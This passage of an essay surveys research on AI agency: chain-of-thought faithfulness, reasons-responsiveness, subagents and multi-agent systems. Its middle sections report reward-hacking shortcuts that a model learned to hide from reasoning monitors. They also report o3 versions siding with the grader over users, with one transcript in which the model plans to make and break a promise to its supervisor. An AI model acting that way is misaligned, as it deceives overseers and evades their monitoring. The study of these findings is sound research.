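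Some researchers think there may be no single right way to identify agents, and so no single right way to divide a system into them. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of a fully automated company run by many AIs. An observer could describe it as a market, as a system that makes predictions or as a single utility maximiser, and it might count as aligned with human aims on one description and misaligned on another. Different descriptions do seem useful for explaining the company's behaviour, but the choice between them doesn't seem to change its effects on people. If the company defrauds its customers, they are harmed even if it counts as aligned on some description.

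A related dispute in 2026 concerned whether agency is a natural kind, a category that exists regardless of how people classify things. In a reply to *Agency is not a natural kind*, one commenter argued that a concept qualifies by being useful in science, and that agency may qualify as well as many concepts in biology do. Subagents could qualify in the same way. The bully doesn't, because anything it helps us predict we could already predict from the assistant's behaviour as a whole. A subagent would be worth believing in if it let us predict what the assistant would do in a situation nobody had tried.

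## Do present AI systems act for reasons?

A definition of autonomy based on reasons applies to existing machines only if some of them respond to reasons. A machine can meet the tracking condition without this ability, since a car with a lane to itself avoids cyclists without recognising any reason to. But Hooker and Kim's autonomous machine must act on reasons it can give, and the professor's email agent must notice considerations she never listed. Philosophers disagree about whether current systems can do these things, partly because they set different standards.

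### Three answers

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that present AI systems do not act for reasons. In their view, bacteria have a basic kind of agency because they constantly adjust to their surroundings to survive. Current AI lacks this agency, they say, because AI systems optimise outcomes that their designers chose, and language models do not learn from events as they happen.

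Full autonomy also requires an agent to set its own goals, have worthwhile options to choose from, and be able to examine and change its values. Those values must be its own rather than the result of manipulation or oppression. Formosa and colleagues compare current systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values they can't critically revise. A language model may output "I respect myself", but it lacks the self-understanding that self-respect involves. Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system might be a limited kind of moral agent without being conscious.

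Part of this case is out of date, because current agents run code and try something else when it fails. They adapt within a task, even if their underlying parameters stay fixed. The comparison with bacteria is also awkward, because evolution gave the bacterium its goal and the bacterium can't revise it either. Formosa and colleagues could reply that survival matters to a bacterium, whereas nothing is at stake for a language model. That may be a real difference in whether a system has interests of its own, but a system without them could still respond to other people's reasons.

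In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rates systems on five dimensions instead of giving a single yes-or-no answer. The dimensions are how far a system pursues goals, runs without intervention, affects the world directly, plans ahead and acts for reasons. A bacterium scores on the first three but not the last two.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin proposed a fairly low bar for acting for reasons. Some reinforcement learning programs choose actions by representing what each would lead to and how valuable the result would be. Butlin argued that these programs act for reasons because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung regards this as only a sophisticated way of pursuing goals. On Dung's account, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different aims and update on new evidence, and can also think about its reasons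 as reasons and accept or reject them. A travel assistant would qualify if it could notice that it was about to choose a hotel for its price, consider whether price was a good reason in this case, and choose differently if not. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without all of these abilities.

Dung's examples of beings that act for reasons are humans and perhaps some intelligent animals. But Dung was writing about language models that could only produce text, and rated them low on affecting the world. Today's agents send messages and run programs, and they write long passages that look like reflection on reasons. Researchers can test whether this apparent reflection affects what the agents do.

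Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, holds that current language models "arguably" already show some responsiveness to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's weak standard requires only some possible situation in which the system would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Sekatskaya points to how models balance the demands to be helpful, honest and harmless. Someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel can't be both a completely honest critic and a supportive friend, and no fixed rule settles how much to say. Sekatskaya argues that a model can find a compromise only by keeping track of what the user wants. It doesn't matter that most models wait for a prompt, because reasoning and starting to act are separate abilities, even though animals that can plan can also start acting unprompted.

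This argument relies on how models appear to behave, and Fischer and Ravizza themselves rejected such a weak standard. But a model that met the standard would still be a counterexample to the claim that no machine responds to reasons at all.

The three accounts disagree more about what counts as acting for a reason than about what models do. Experiments can show whether a model's behaviour varies with the considerations it is given, as Sekatskaya thinks it does. They can also show whether the reasons a model writes down influence what it does, which is necessary for its written reflection to count as reflection in Dung's sense. But no experiment on a model's behaviour could show that its values are its own in Formosa and colleagues' sense.

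### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The simplest test is to change a step in the text and see whether the answer changes to match. However, a model could pass without having relied on the original step, because it might reread the altered text and follow it.

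Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this test with one that leaves the text unchanged. They gave two small language models lists of facts about made-up names and asked questions that take two to six steps to answer. Suppose a list includes the facts that Bal's teacher is Dorn, Dorn's neighbour is Kesh and Tull's neighbour is Mirv. Asked for the neighbour of Bal's teacher, the model writes "Dorn" as its first step and then answers "Kesh". The researchers then run the model on a list in which Bal's teacher is Tull and record its internal activity as it writes "Tull". They copy this activity into the first run at the point where the model wrote "Dorn". The text still reads "Dorn", but if the model uses that step to find the answer, it should now answer "Mirv".

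The table shows how often each kind of change produced the predicted answer.

| What the researchers changed | Larger model (Qwen3-4B) | Smaller model (Qwen3-1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| The written step | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| The internal activity at that step | 76.9% | 54.8% |

Copying the activity to a random place in the larger model's text instead produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. Changing how the model represented the original fact in the question produced it 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly as much influence as they could have had. The smaller model relied on its steps less as the questions got harder, with the rate falling from 68.4% for two steps to 29.7% for six, while the larger model's rate barely changed. Editing the larger model's text was most misleading on the easiest questions, where it overstated the model's reliance on the steps by about 20 percentage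 points.

A model's written reasoning can therefore be a real cause of its answer. But these models had nothing to gain by concealing a step, and there is only one way to work out the answer to a lookup question. A model that makes a choice may have several reasons and mention only the one that sounds best.

An experiment on navigation studied something closer to a choice. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that replacing a model's written reasoning changed its decisions about which way to go. To check that the model wasn't just copying phrases such as "turn right", a second test kept the reasoning plausible but reversed its conclusion. This doesn't fully rule out copying, because a model that ignored the argument and copied the conclusion would also go the other way. A better test would change a premise, such as whether the road on the right was blocked, and leave the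 model to draw the conclusion.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal concepts that a model uses both when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly. They removed those concepts and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. The effect depended heavily on which layer of the network they altered. They conclude that finding similar concepts in both cases does not establish that those concepts drive the answer.

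Training can also make what a model writes a less reliable guide to what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that applying the penalty to the reasoning caused the decline.

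If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end, while the number it mentioned had fallen by only about a tenth. The run was not part of any production model, so these figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

Written reasoning may become less informative even without such penalties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can solve problems without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, and training on text produced by other models, could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through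 their reasoning. There are already signs of this in OpenAI's own safety tests. A passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor* reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

Google's result suggests that trying to enforce Hooker and Kim's tests through training may backfire. If developers penalise a model for stating bad reasons, it may stop stating them and behave as before. But taking a shortcut without mentioning it doesn't prove that the model had a hidden reason, because training may have made the shortcut a habit. To tell the two apart, researchers need to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

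### Whose reasons a model follows

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with models' beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their work during training. A model that tries to please its users behaves like one that tries to score well with its grader, as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented news articles, company memos and other documents in which, for example, the grader gave higher scores to code with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy learned the reverse.

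They used documents because a model might disbelieve such claims in its instructions, or recognise them as a test. They described two authorities at once because, in early experiments, models that learned what one authority preferred tended to assume that the others agreed, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

To measure whose side a model takes, let *R*₁ be the share of its solutions with some feature when the grader wants that feature and the other authority doesn't, and let *R*₂ be the share when their preferences are reversed. The measure is

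Δ = ln( *R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁) ) − ln( *R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂) )

The logarithms compensate for the limited room that a share close to 0 or 100% has to move. A positive result means the model sides with the grader, and a negative result means it sides with the other authority. A result near zero is ambiguous, because the model may be ignoring both authorities or giving them equal weight.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an imaginary EU law.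 The models' preferences among those other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more obedient to everyone. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on two of the sets.

Another experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

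| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, whether or not its developers wanted the same thing. In one transcript selected by the researchers, it recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as a serious failure, predicted that the grader would only run tests on the code, and concluded that it should make the promise and break it. In a second experiment, where models could falsify regulatory reports, the late version was also much more sensitive than the early one to what the grader wanted.

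A difference of 78 percentage points is hard to explain as a habit. If acting for a reason means acting on a motivating reason, the late version does so more clearly than the early one. Yet the late version is further from satisfying the tracking condition, because its behaviour varies with the grader's preferences when it should vary with those of the people it works for. Reinforcement learning seems to have caused both changes.

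Unlike reading a model's reasoning, the method can detect a reason that the model never states. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic suppressed its Claude Fable 5 model's internal representation of its grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its scores in training, so the representation was affecting what it did.

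But the method can't show whether a model values a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The results also depend on invented documents, which may have changed more than the belief they targeted. Both versions of the documents made the early model break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either figure alone. The versions of o3 in these experiments had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

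### Facts that should and should not matter

An agent that responds to moral reasons should change its judgement when a relevant fact changes, but not when only irrelevant facts change. Baum and colleagues doubted that language models could pick out the relevant facts in a messy situation, and cited earlier research by Daniel Kilov and others. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) have since reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They generated 1,000 short cases about matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, both on its own and with unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat logs added.

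The additions often changed how many features a model listed. But when Kilov and colleagues used a program to compare the meanings of the lists, the similarity stayed above the threshold they had set. With this method, they don't have to decide which list is correct or trust another language model to decide. But a model that listed the same vague considerations for every case would also look stable. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the cases without additions. Because the program measures overall similarity, it might also miss a small but decisive difference, such as whether a patient had consented.

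A model can list a consideration without giving it the right weight. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered the verdict 7.5% of the time. This is about what one would expect by chance, since the models gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time when they judged an identical dilemma again. Retelling the same events from a different point of view altered the verdict 24.3% of the time.

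How the researchers asked mattered even more. They asked for a verdict and then an explanation, asked for the explanation first, or presented the dilemma with no instructions. A model gave the same verdict all three ways in only 35.7% of cases. Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers classified the free-form answers, because two people who sorted a sample of them into the five possible verdicts agreed only 66% of the time. But even the two methods that asked for a definite verdict produced the same one only 67.6% of the time.

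Some of the verdicts that changed with point of view could be sensible. People who describe their own quarrels tend to favour themselves, so a judge might reasonably trust them less than a neutral narrator. A verdict that depends on whether the explanation comes first is much harder to defend.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added sentences that might influence a verdict. Models blamed narrators more if they admitted "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", and also if they reported that most people they had talked to thought they had overreacted. The first sentence gives a relevant fact about the narrator's conduct. The second is weak evidence at best, because those people may have heard only one side. The models' response to the admission is therefore not good evidence that they can tell which facts matter.

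Models may identify the same considerations each time but weigh them differently, which would reconcile these results with those of Kilov and colleagues. The choice of cases could also explain the difference. Kilov and colleagues selected cases with especially clear moral content, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, about which people might well change their minds too.

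Neither study set out to change the facts that should decide a case. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) comes closer by using changes known to alter people's moral judgements, such as how an outcome is described or how closely the people involved are related. Such tests can show whether models are sensitive to the same things as people. But describing an outcome differently doesn't give anyone a new moral reason, so a model that matched people's judgements might only be repeating their mistakes. To test for responsiveness to normative reasons, researchers need pairs of cases that differ in a way that clearly matters, such as a safe dose and a harmful one. They also need to check whether the model withholds the harmful dose, because it could describe the danger correctly and still provide it.

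## Are the parts found inside a language model agents?

The written reasoning of recent language models often reads like a conversation, with a proposed answer followed by an objection and then another attempt. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained to reason do better partly because they simulate several perspectives that question and correct one another. They call this a "society of thought" and cite Minsky's *The Society of Mind* as a forerunner. If the perspectives were agents, a language model would be a working example of one agent made of many. But "perspectives" might only describe the kind of text a single system writes.

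### Counting voices

Kim and colleagues had six models write out their reasoning on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models, which developers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Kim and colleagues mainly compared these with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which came from the same base models but lacked that training.

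Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often four "conversational behaviours" occurred. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the reasoning models were to show each behaviour more than once on a problem, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the text.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
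| Shifting to another viewpoint or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance, which is a problem for a theory about internal debate. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.2 conflicts per problem and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.5, but DeepSeek-R1 also wrote much more. The behaviours were more common on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 changed viewpoint or approach about seven times on a typical graduate-level science question and 1.5 times on a simple true-or-false logic exercise.

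The judge also counted the perspectives in each piece of reasoning. It filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire on behalf of each perspective, described that perspective's expertise and decided which passages belonged to it. It found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's work on a chemistry problem, including one that recalled similar reactions and a "critical verifier" that rechecked assumptions, but only one in DeepSeek-V3's work on the same problem. A LessWrong commentary, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, estimates from one of the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives and the other models 1.4. The perspectives in reasoning models also differed more in personality, especially in how agreeable and anxious they seemed.

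To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It matched 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether the judge can recognise when there is only one. Transcripts of individuals thinking aloud would have tested that.

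This gap matters because the judge's instructions list corrections, moves from calculating to checking, and words such as "wait" and "actually" as possible signs of a new perspective. By that standard, someone who adds up a restaurant bill, checks the total and fixes a mistake could count as two or three perspectives. In one example, a small model listed several failed attempts at a number puzzle and then wrote "None of these combinations seem to solve the problem." The judge assigned the attempts to one persona and the remark to another.

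Kim and colleagues also take the model's use of "we" in this example as a sign that the personas recognise themselves as a group. But mathematicians working alone routinely write "we", and the word also appears in the single-voice solutions that the researchers used for training.

### Turning up surprise

Kim and colleagues couldn't tell whether the voices help just by counting them, so they also altered a model's internal activity. They used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into "features" that each tend to respond to something recognisable. From 32,768 features they chose one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!". About 66% of its activity occurred in conversational text.

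Strengthening this feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on 1,024 puzzles from the Countdown game, in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. All four conversational behaviours increased when the feature was strengthened and decreased when it was pushed the other way.

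The researchers then tried 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 others. The conversational features improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points more than the others, so the result isn't unique to one feature. But the surprise feature improved it by nearly 28 points, so most of that gain must come from something more specific than a conversational style.

One candidate is persistence. With the surprise feature strengthened, the model compared its results with the target about six more times per puzzle and backtracked more. In one example, it had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the strengthening, it wrote a short paragraph and gave an answer that used numbers it hadn't been given, such as 2.5. With it, the model kept trying combinations until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The accuracy figures don't account for how much the model wrote, so part of the gain may come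 from searching for longer.

Kim and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Their statistical analysis attributes only about a fifth of the feature's effect to checking, backtracking and two other problem-solving habits. The division is rough because it depends on how sentences are categorised. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict between perspectives, while checking covers only explicit comparisons with the target. The remaining four-fifths also includes every way the feature improved accuracy other than through the four habits, so it doesn't measure the benefit of conversation.

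Strengthening the surprise feature also activated more of the features that language models had labelled as relating to personality or expertise. Kim and colleagues regard this as internal evidence of more diverse perspectives, but the labels are too unreliable to support that. The "expertise" features that became more active include one labelled as alternative medicine and one as automotive engineering, neither of which helps with arithmetic. Another feature appears in both lists, with a label about social interaction in the personality list and one about the properties of integers in the expertise list. The second label is more plausible, because the model was solving number puzzles.

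### Dialogue against monologue

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation would appear without being rewarded. They trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown puzzles for 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Correct answers earned 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common throughout training, while changes of viewpoint increased until about step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the model was mostly replacing one approach with another instead of combining them.

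Conversational text can therefore develop because it accompanies correct answers. But checking increased even more over the same period. The model may have learned to check its work, and people who check their work in writing tend to raise questions and objections.

The researchers separated the form of the reasoning from its content by having a larger model solve 600 problems twice, once as a dialogue between two to four characters and once as a monologue. They kept only problems with correct solutions, fine-tuned small models on one format or the other, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all the models. The table shows accuracy on Countdown puzzles.

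| Model and stage of training | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

According to *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, the Qwen model without any fine-tuning had reached only about 6% accuracy by step 40, so both formats helped. Dialogue sped up learning for both Qwen and Llama, but the two fine-tuned Qwen models eventually reached nearly the same accuracy, while the gap between the Llama models widened.

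This is the best evidence that dialogue itself matters, because the problems and final answers were the same. But the solutions differed in more than format. In one published example, a character rejects the numbers 2 and 7 because it thinks they have a common factor, and a second character points out that they don't. The monologue for that problem doesn't contain the mistake, so it doesn't show how to correct one. Two other pairs don't differ in this way, and it is unclear how common such corrections were. But the instructions for writing the dialogues included a note that disagreement can be helpful, while those for the monologues specified only step-by-step reasoning.

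A fairer comparison would use monologues with the same mistakes and corrections, such as "I rejected 2 and 7, but they have no common factor after all." If dialogues still worked better, the separate voices would be adding something beyond self-correction.

Kim and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on arithmetic dialogues learned faster to judge whether political claims were true. This suggests that the models had learned something general. However, the researchers compared them with models that had no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on monologues might have helped just as much.

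### From voices to a society

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* accepts that conversation aids reasoning, but describes three mechanisms that fit the evidence. The model may repeat patterns of speech that have proved useful. It may combine hypotheses and strategies in a way that happens to produce text resembling a conversation. Or it may represent several reasoners who exchange ideas, which is the only one of the three mechanisms that involves anything like subagents.

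Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who both worked on the original study, make a much broader claim with Bratton in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They write of a society of thought "debating inside every reasoning model", and consider this an example of a general truth that intelligence is social. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and the next will come from large numbers of people and AI systems working together. An agent with a difficult problem might create a group of agents to work on it, and one of these might create another group for part of the problem, which would be a practical version of Kulveit's agents made of agents.

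Evans and colleagues conclude that people should put as much effort into designing institutions for AI agents as into designing the agents. A court works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to have similar roles and to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

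Evans and colleagues' general claim about reasoning models goes beyond the evidence, which comes from comparing only two such models with their counterparts. They also write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' greater accuracy on hard problems, but the original analysis attributed a little over 20% of the advantage to social behaviours, based on statistical associations in text the models had already written. The institutional proposal doesn't depend on these claims, because an auditor with its own instructions and access to a company's records can check the hiring software whether or not either system contains a society.

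Simulated voices may also lack lasting goals. A novelist can write a quarrel between two characters without having two agents in her head, since she decides what both say and can drop either one at the end of the chapter. The judge in the study identified perspectives separately for each problem, and nobody checked whether the "critical verifier" in one chemistry problem reappeared with the same aims in the next. By contrast, each subagent in the game of Pac-Boy had its own reward, which stayed the same throughout.

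Some critics object even to calling the text "thinking". *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a blog post about one such critique, adds that it may never be possible to look inside a language model's cognitive processes. This seems too pessimistic, because researchers have changed a model's answer by altering its internal activity at a written step. Those experiments show that the step affected the answer, but not that a separate reasoner produced it.

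### One agent with tools, or several agents

The same question comes up for software that developers build from several agents. Goldberg (2024), in *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, imagines a program that teaches people about a topic. It calls one agent to find documents, another to discard irrelevant ones and a third to write a summary. If the developer instead describes the three as "tools" used by a single agent, the program works the same way. Goldberg calls the two descriptions "notational variants", and argues that giving the parts different instructions, tools, opinions or underlying models doesn't make them separate agents.

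Goldberg thinks memory does make a difference. For a system to contain more than one agent, at least some of its parts must have a state that the others can't see and that lasts from one call to the next. Suppose one part writes code and another verifies it. If the verifier starts afresh every time, it is no more an agent than a function that the coder calls. If it remembers its earlier comments and uses them to judge the next version, the system has two agents. Goldberg would still count two even if a programmer built both parts inside what she calls a single agent.

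*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives conditions under which the number of agents makes no difference. It considers workflows in which every agent runs on the same language model and differs only in its instructions, its tools and when its turn comes. The alternative is one agent that plays all the roles in a single conversation. At each step *t*, both versions produce a message

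*mₜ* ~ *b*( · | *pᵢ*, *hₜ₋₁* )

where *b* is the language model, *pᵢ* is the instructions for role *i*, and *hₜ₋₁* is everything said so far. The symbol ~ means that the message is drawn from the probabilities the model assigns. The two versions are equivalent under three conditions:

- Using a tool in the same way always has the same effect.
- The choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
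- The model chooses its words by a fixed rule, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof goes message by message. Both versions start with the same history, so they produce the same first message. They then have the same history for the second message, and so on to the end.

The experiments compared the two arrangements using workflows designed automatically by two programs, AFlow and OneFlow. Every role used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. Scores are out of 100.

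| Task | AFlow, several agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, several agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
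| Reading and calculation (DROP) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

One agent usually did about as well as several. The largest difference was on HotpotQA, where the single agent scored 3.7 points lower, and all the other differences were 2 points or less. A single agent was also usually cheaper, because it can reuse its processing of earlier text. Running the AFlow workflow on HotpotQA would cost an estimated $0.53 with one agent and $1.44 with several.

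The scores are not identical because the experiment didn't fully meet the conditions of the proof. The single agent had access to the whole conversation, whereas the separate agents received only what the workflow passed to them. Extra context can help or distract a model. This supports Goldberg's view that the important question is what information each part has.

One model can't take the role of a different model in this way, so the proof doesn't extend to workflows that mix models. Goldberg would not treat even this as a real difference, because a single agent can call several models. Similar scores are also weaker evidence than the proof, because two systems can do equally well on a test and work quite differently.

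When all the roles share one history, the number of agents depends only on how we describe the system. This seems to apply to the voices in a model's written reasoning, since they all contribute to one text that the model can read in full. A voice could still have private information if the network used some of its internal activity only when writing that voice. Kim and colleagues did not test for this.

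### Three tests for a subagent

Researchers can't tell from a language model's output alone whether its parts are agents, because any pattern of behaviour can be divided into subagents in many ways. They would have to change something and see which description predicted the result. For example, they might suspect that a model contains a verifier that wants the model's answers to be correct.

Researchers could start by looking for a stable aim, which an agent would pursue by different methods in different circumstances. If a verifier inside the model is an agent, it should look for another check, such as a rough estimate, when the model can't repeat a calculation. It should flag false steps in a travel booking as well as in an arithmetic puzzle, and it should leave correct steps alone. A mere habit of writing "wait" would appear whether or not there was an error. The aim should also stay the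 same when the user rewords the request or asks the model to adopt a different persona.

A second test is whether researchers can remove the verifier's influence separately. Suppressing the internal activity linked to the verifier should reduce checking but leave the model just as able to think of ideas. Suppressing the activity that produces ideas should reduce ideas but leave checking intact. The surprise feature fails this test because strengthening it increased every conversational behaviour and all four problem-solving habits. It behaves more like a control on the whole conversation than like one participant.

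Passing the test would not be enough to show that a part is an agent. A mechanic can remove a car's speedometer without affecting the engine, but the speedometer is not an agent. Failing would not be decisive either, since other parts of a network may take over the function of a part that researchers suppress.

The most demanding test is prediction. Researchers could fit a single-agent description and a subagent description to the same data, then compare them on new tasks and new interventions. One way to rate a description *M* is to average its log score, the measure Lee and colleagues used for utility, over what the model actually did:

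Score(*M*) = (1/*N*) × Σ ln *P_M*(*bₙ* | *sₙ*)

Here *bₙ* is the model's behaviour in situation *sₙ*, and *N* is the number of situations. If one description gives each observed behaviour a probability of 0.8 and the other gives each 0.5, they score about −0.22 and −0.69, so the first is better.

Many findings would fit a model made of several agents as well as a model that is a single agent. Models write more text that reads like a conversation when problems are harder, but a single agent would also check its work more when it was unsure. If weakening the supposed verifier made a model finish sooner, that would fit both descriptions too, because a single agent that had come to care less about accuracy would also finish sooner.

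Cases in which the parts act on different information would be more revealing. Suppose a model often points out an error correctly and then uses the faulty step anyway. This would be an unexplained lapse if the model were described as having one set of beliefs. Describing it as two parts, only one of which had registered the error, might make it possible to predict when the lapse would happen.

Some systems built from language models could pass these tests. Goldberg describes agents that negotiate while each keeps its range of acceptable offers private. Each agent's range gives it a stable aim, and a developer could replace one agent without changing the other's range. An observer who knew both ranges could predict when the talks would fail, which would be much harder if they treated the pair as a single agent with a single aim.

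## Can the whole respond to reasons when its parts do not?

Prediction is one way to decide how many agents a system contains. Another is to ask which beliefs and aims have to fit together. In *The Bounds of Agency*, the philosopher Carol Rovane (1998) argues that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which means settling the conflicts among a set of beliefs and aims from a single point of view. A woman who has promised to work on Saturday but also intends to go sailing has a conflict to settle, but if she intends to work and her brother intends to sail, neither of them has one.

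If this is right, a whole might respond to reasons even though its parts can't, as long as something brings their beliefs and aims together. It would also mean a whole might fail to respond even though each of its parts can.

### Where one agent ends

The test doesn't mention bodies, so it allows several human beings to form one person and one human being to contain several. Rovane (2006), in *Why do individuals matter?*, gives Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde as the best-known fictional case of two persons in one man. She grants that people may doubt whether either has ever happened, but thinks both are close to things that do happen. People who work on a joint project achieve some of the unity of a single person, and some people with dissociative disorders show more than one centre of unity.

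Two other views draw the boundaries differently. "Animalists" hold that persons simply are animals, according to Metapsychology's review of *The Bounds of Agency*. John Locke, like Rovane, distinguished persons from animals, but he took a person to be a unified consciousness rather than a rational point of view. A company would not be a person on either view, because it is not an animal and presumably has no experiences of its own.

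If Jekyll promises to return a book and Hyde burns it, an animalist would say that one man broke his promise. A follower of Locke would say it depends on whether Hyde is conscious of having made the promise. For Rovane, it depends on whether the two try to settle their conflicts from one point of view. If they don't, Jekyll's promise commits Hyde no more than a stranger's would. The animalist's answer has a practical advantage, since a court can only lock up the body they share. Rovane thinks common sense supports both the animalist and the Lockean, so any solution has to revise something people believe.

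A commitment also seems to need somebody to make it, which is awkward if the commitment is what makes somebody a person. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, describes rational unity as always the product of effort and will. In a group, the members can make this effort because they are already agents. It is less clear who makes it in a single human being. Rovane could reply that a person just is a set of thoughts that bear on one another, with no separate thinker, but then the thoughts have to unify themselves.

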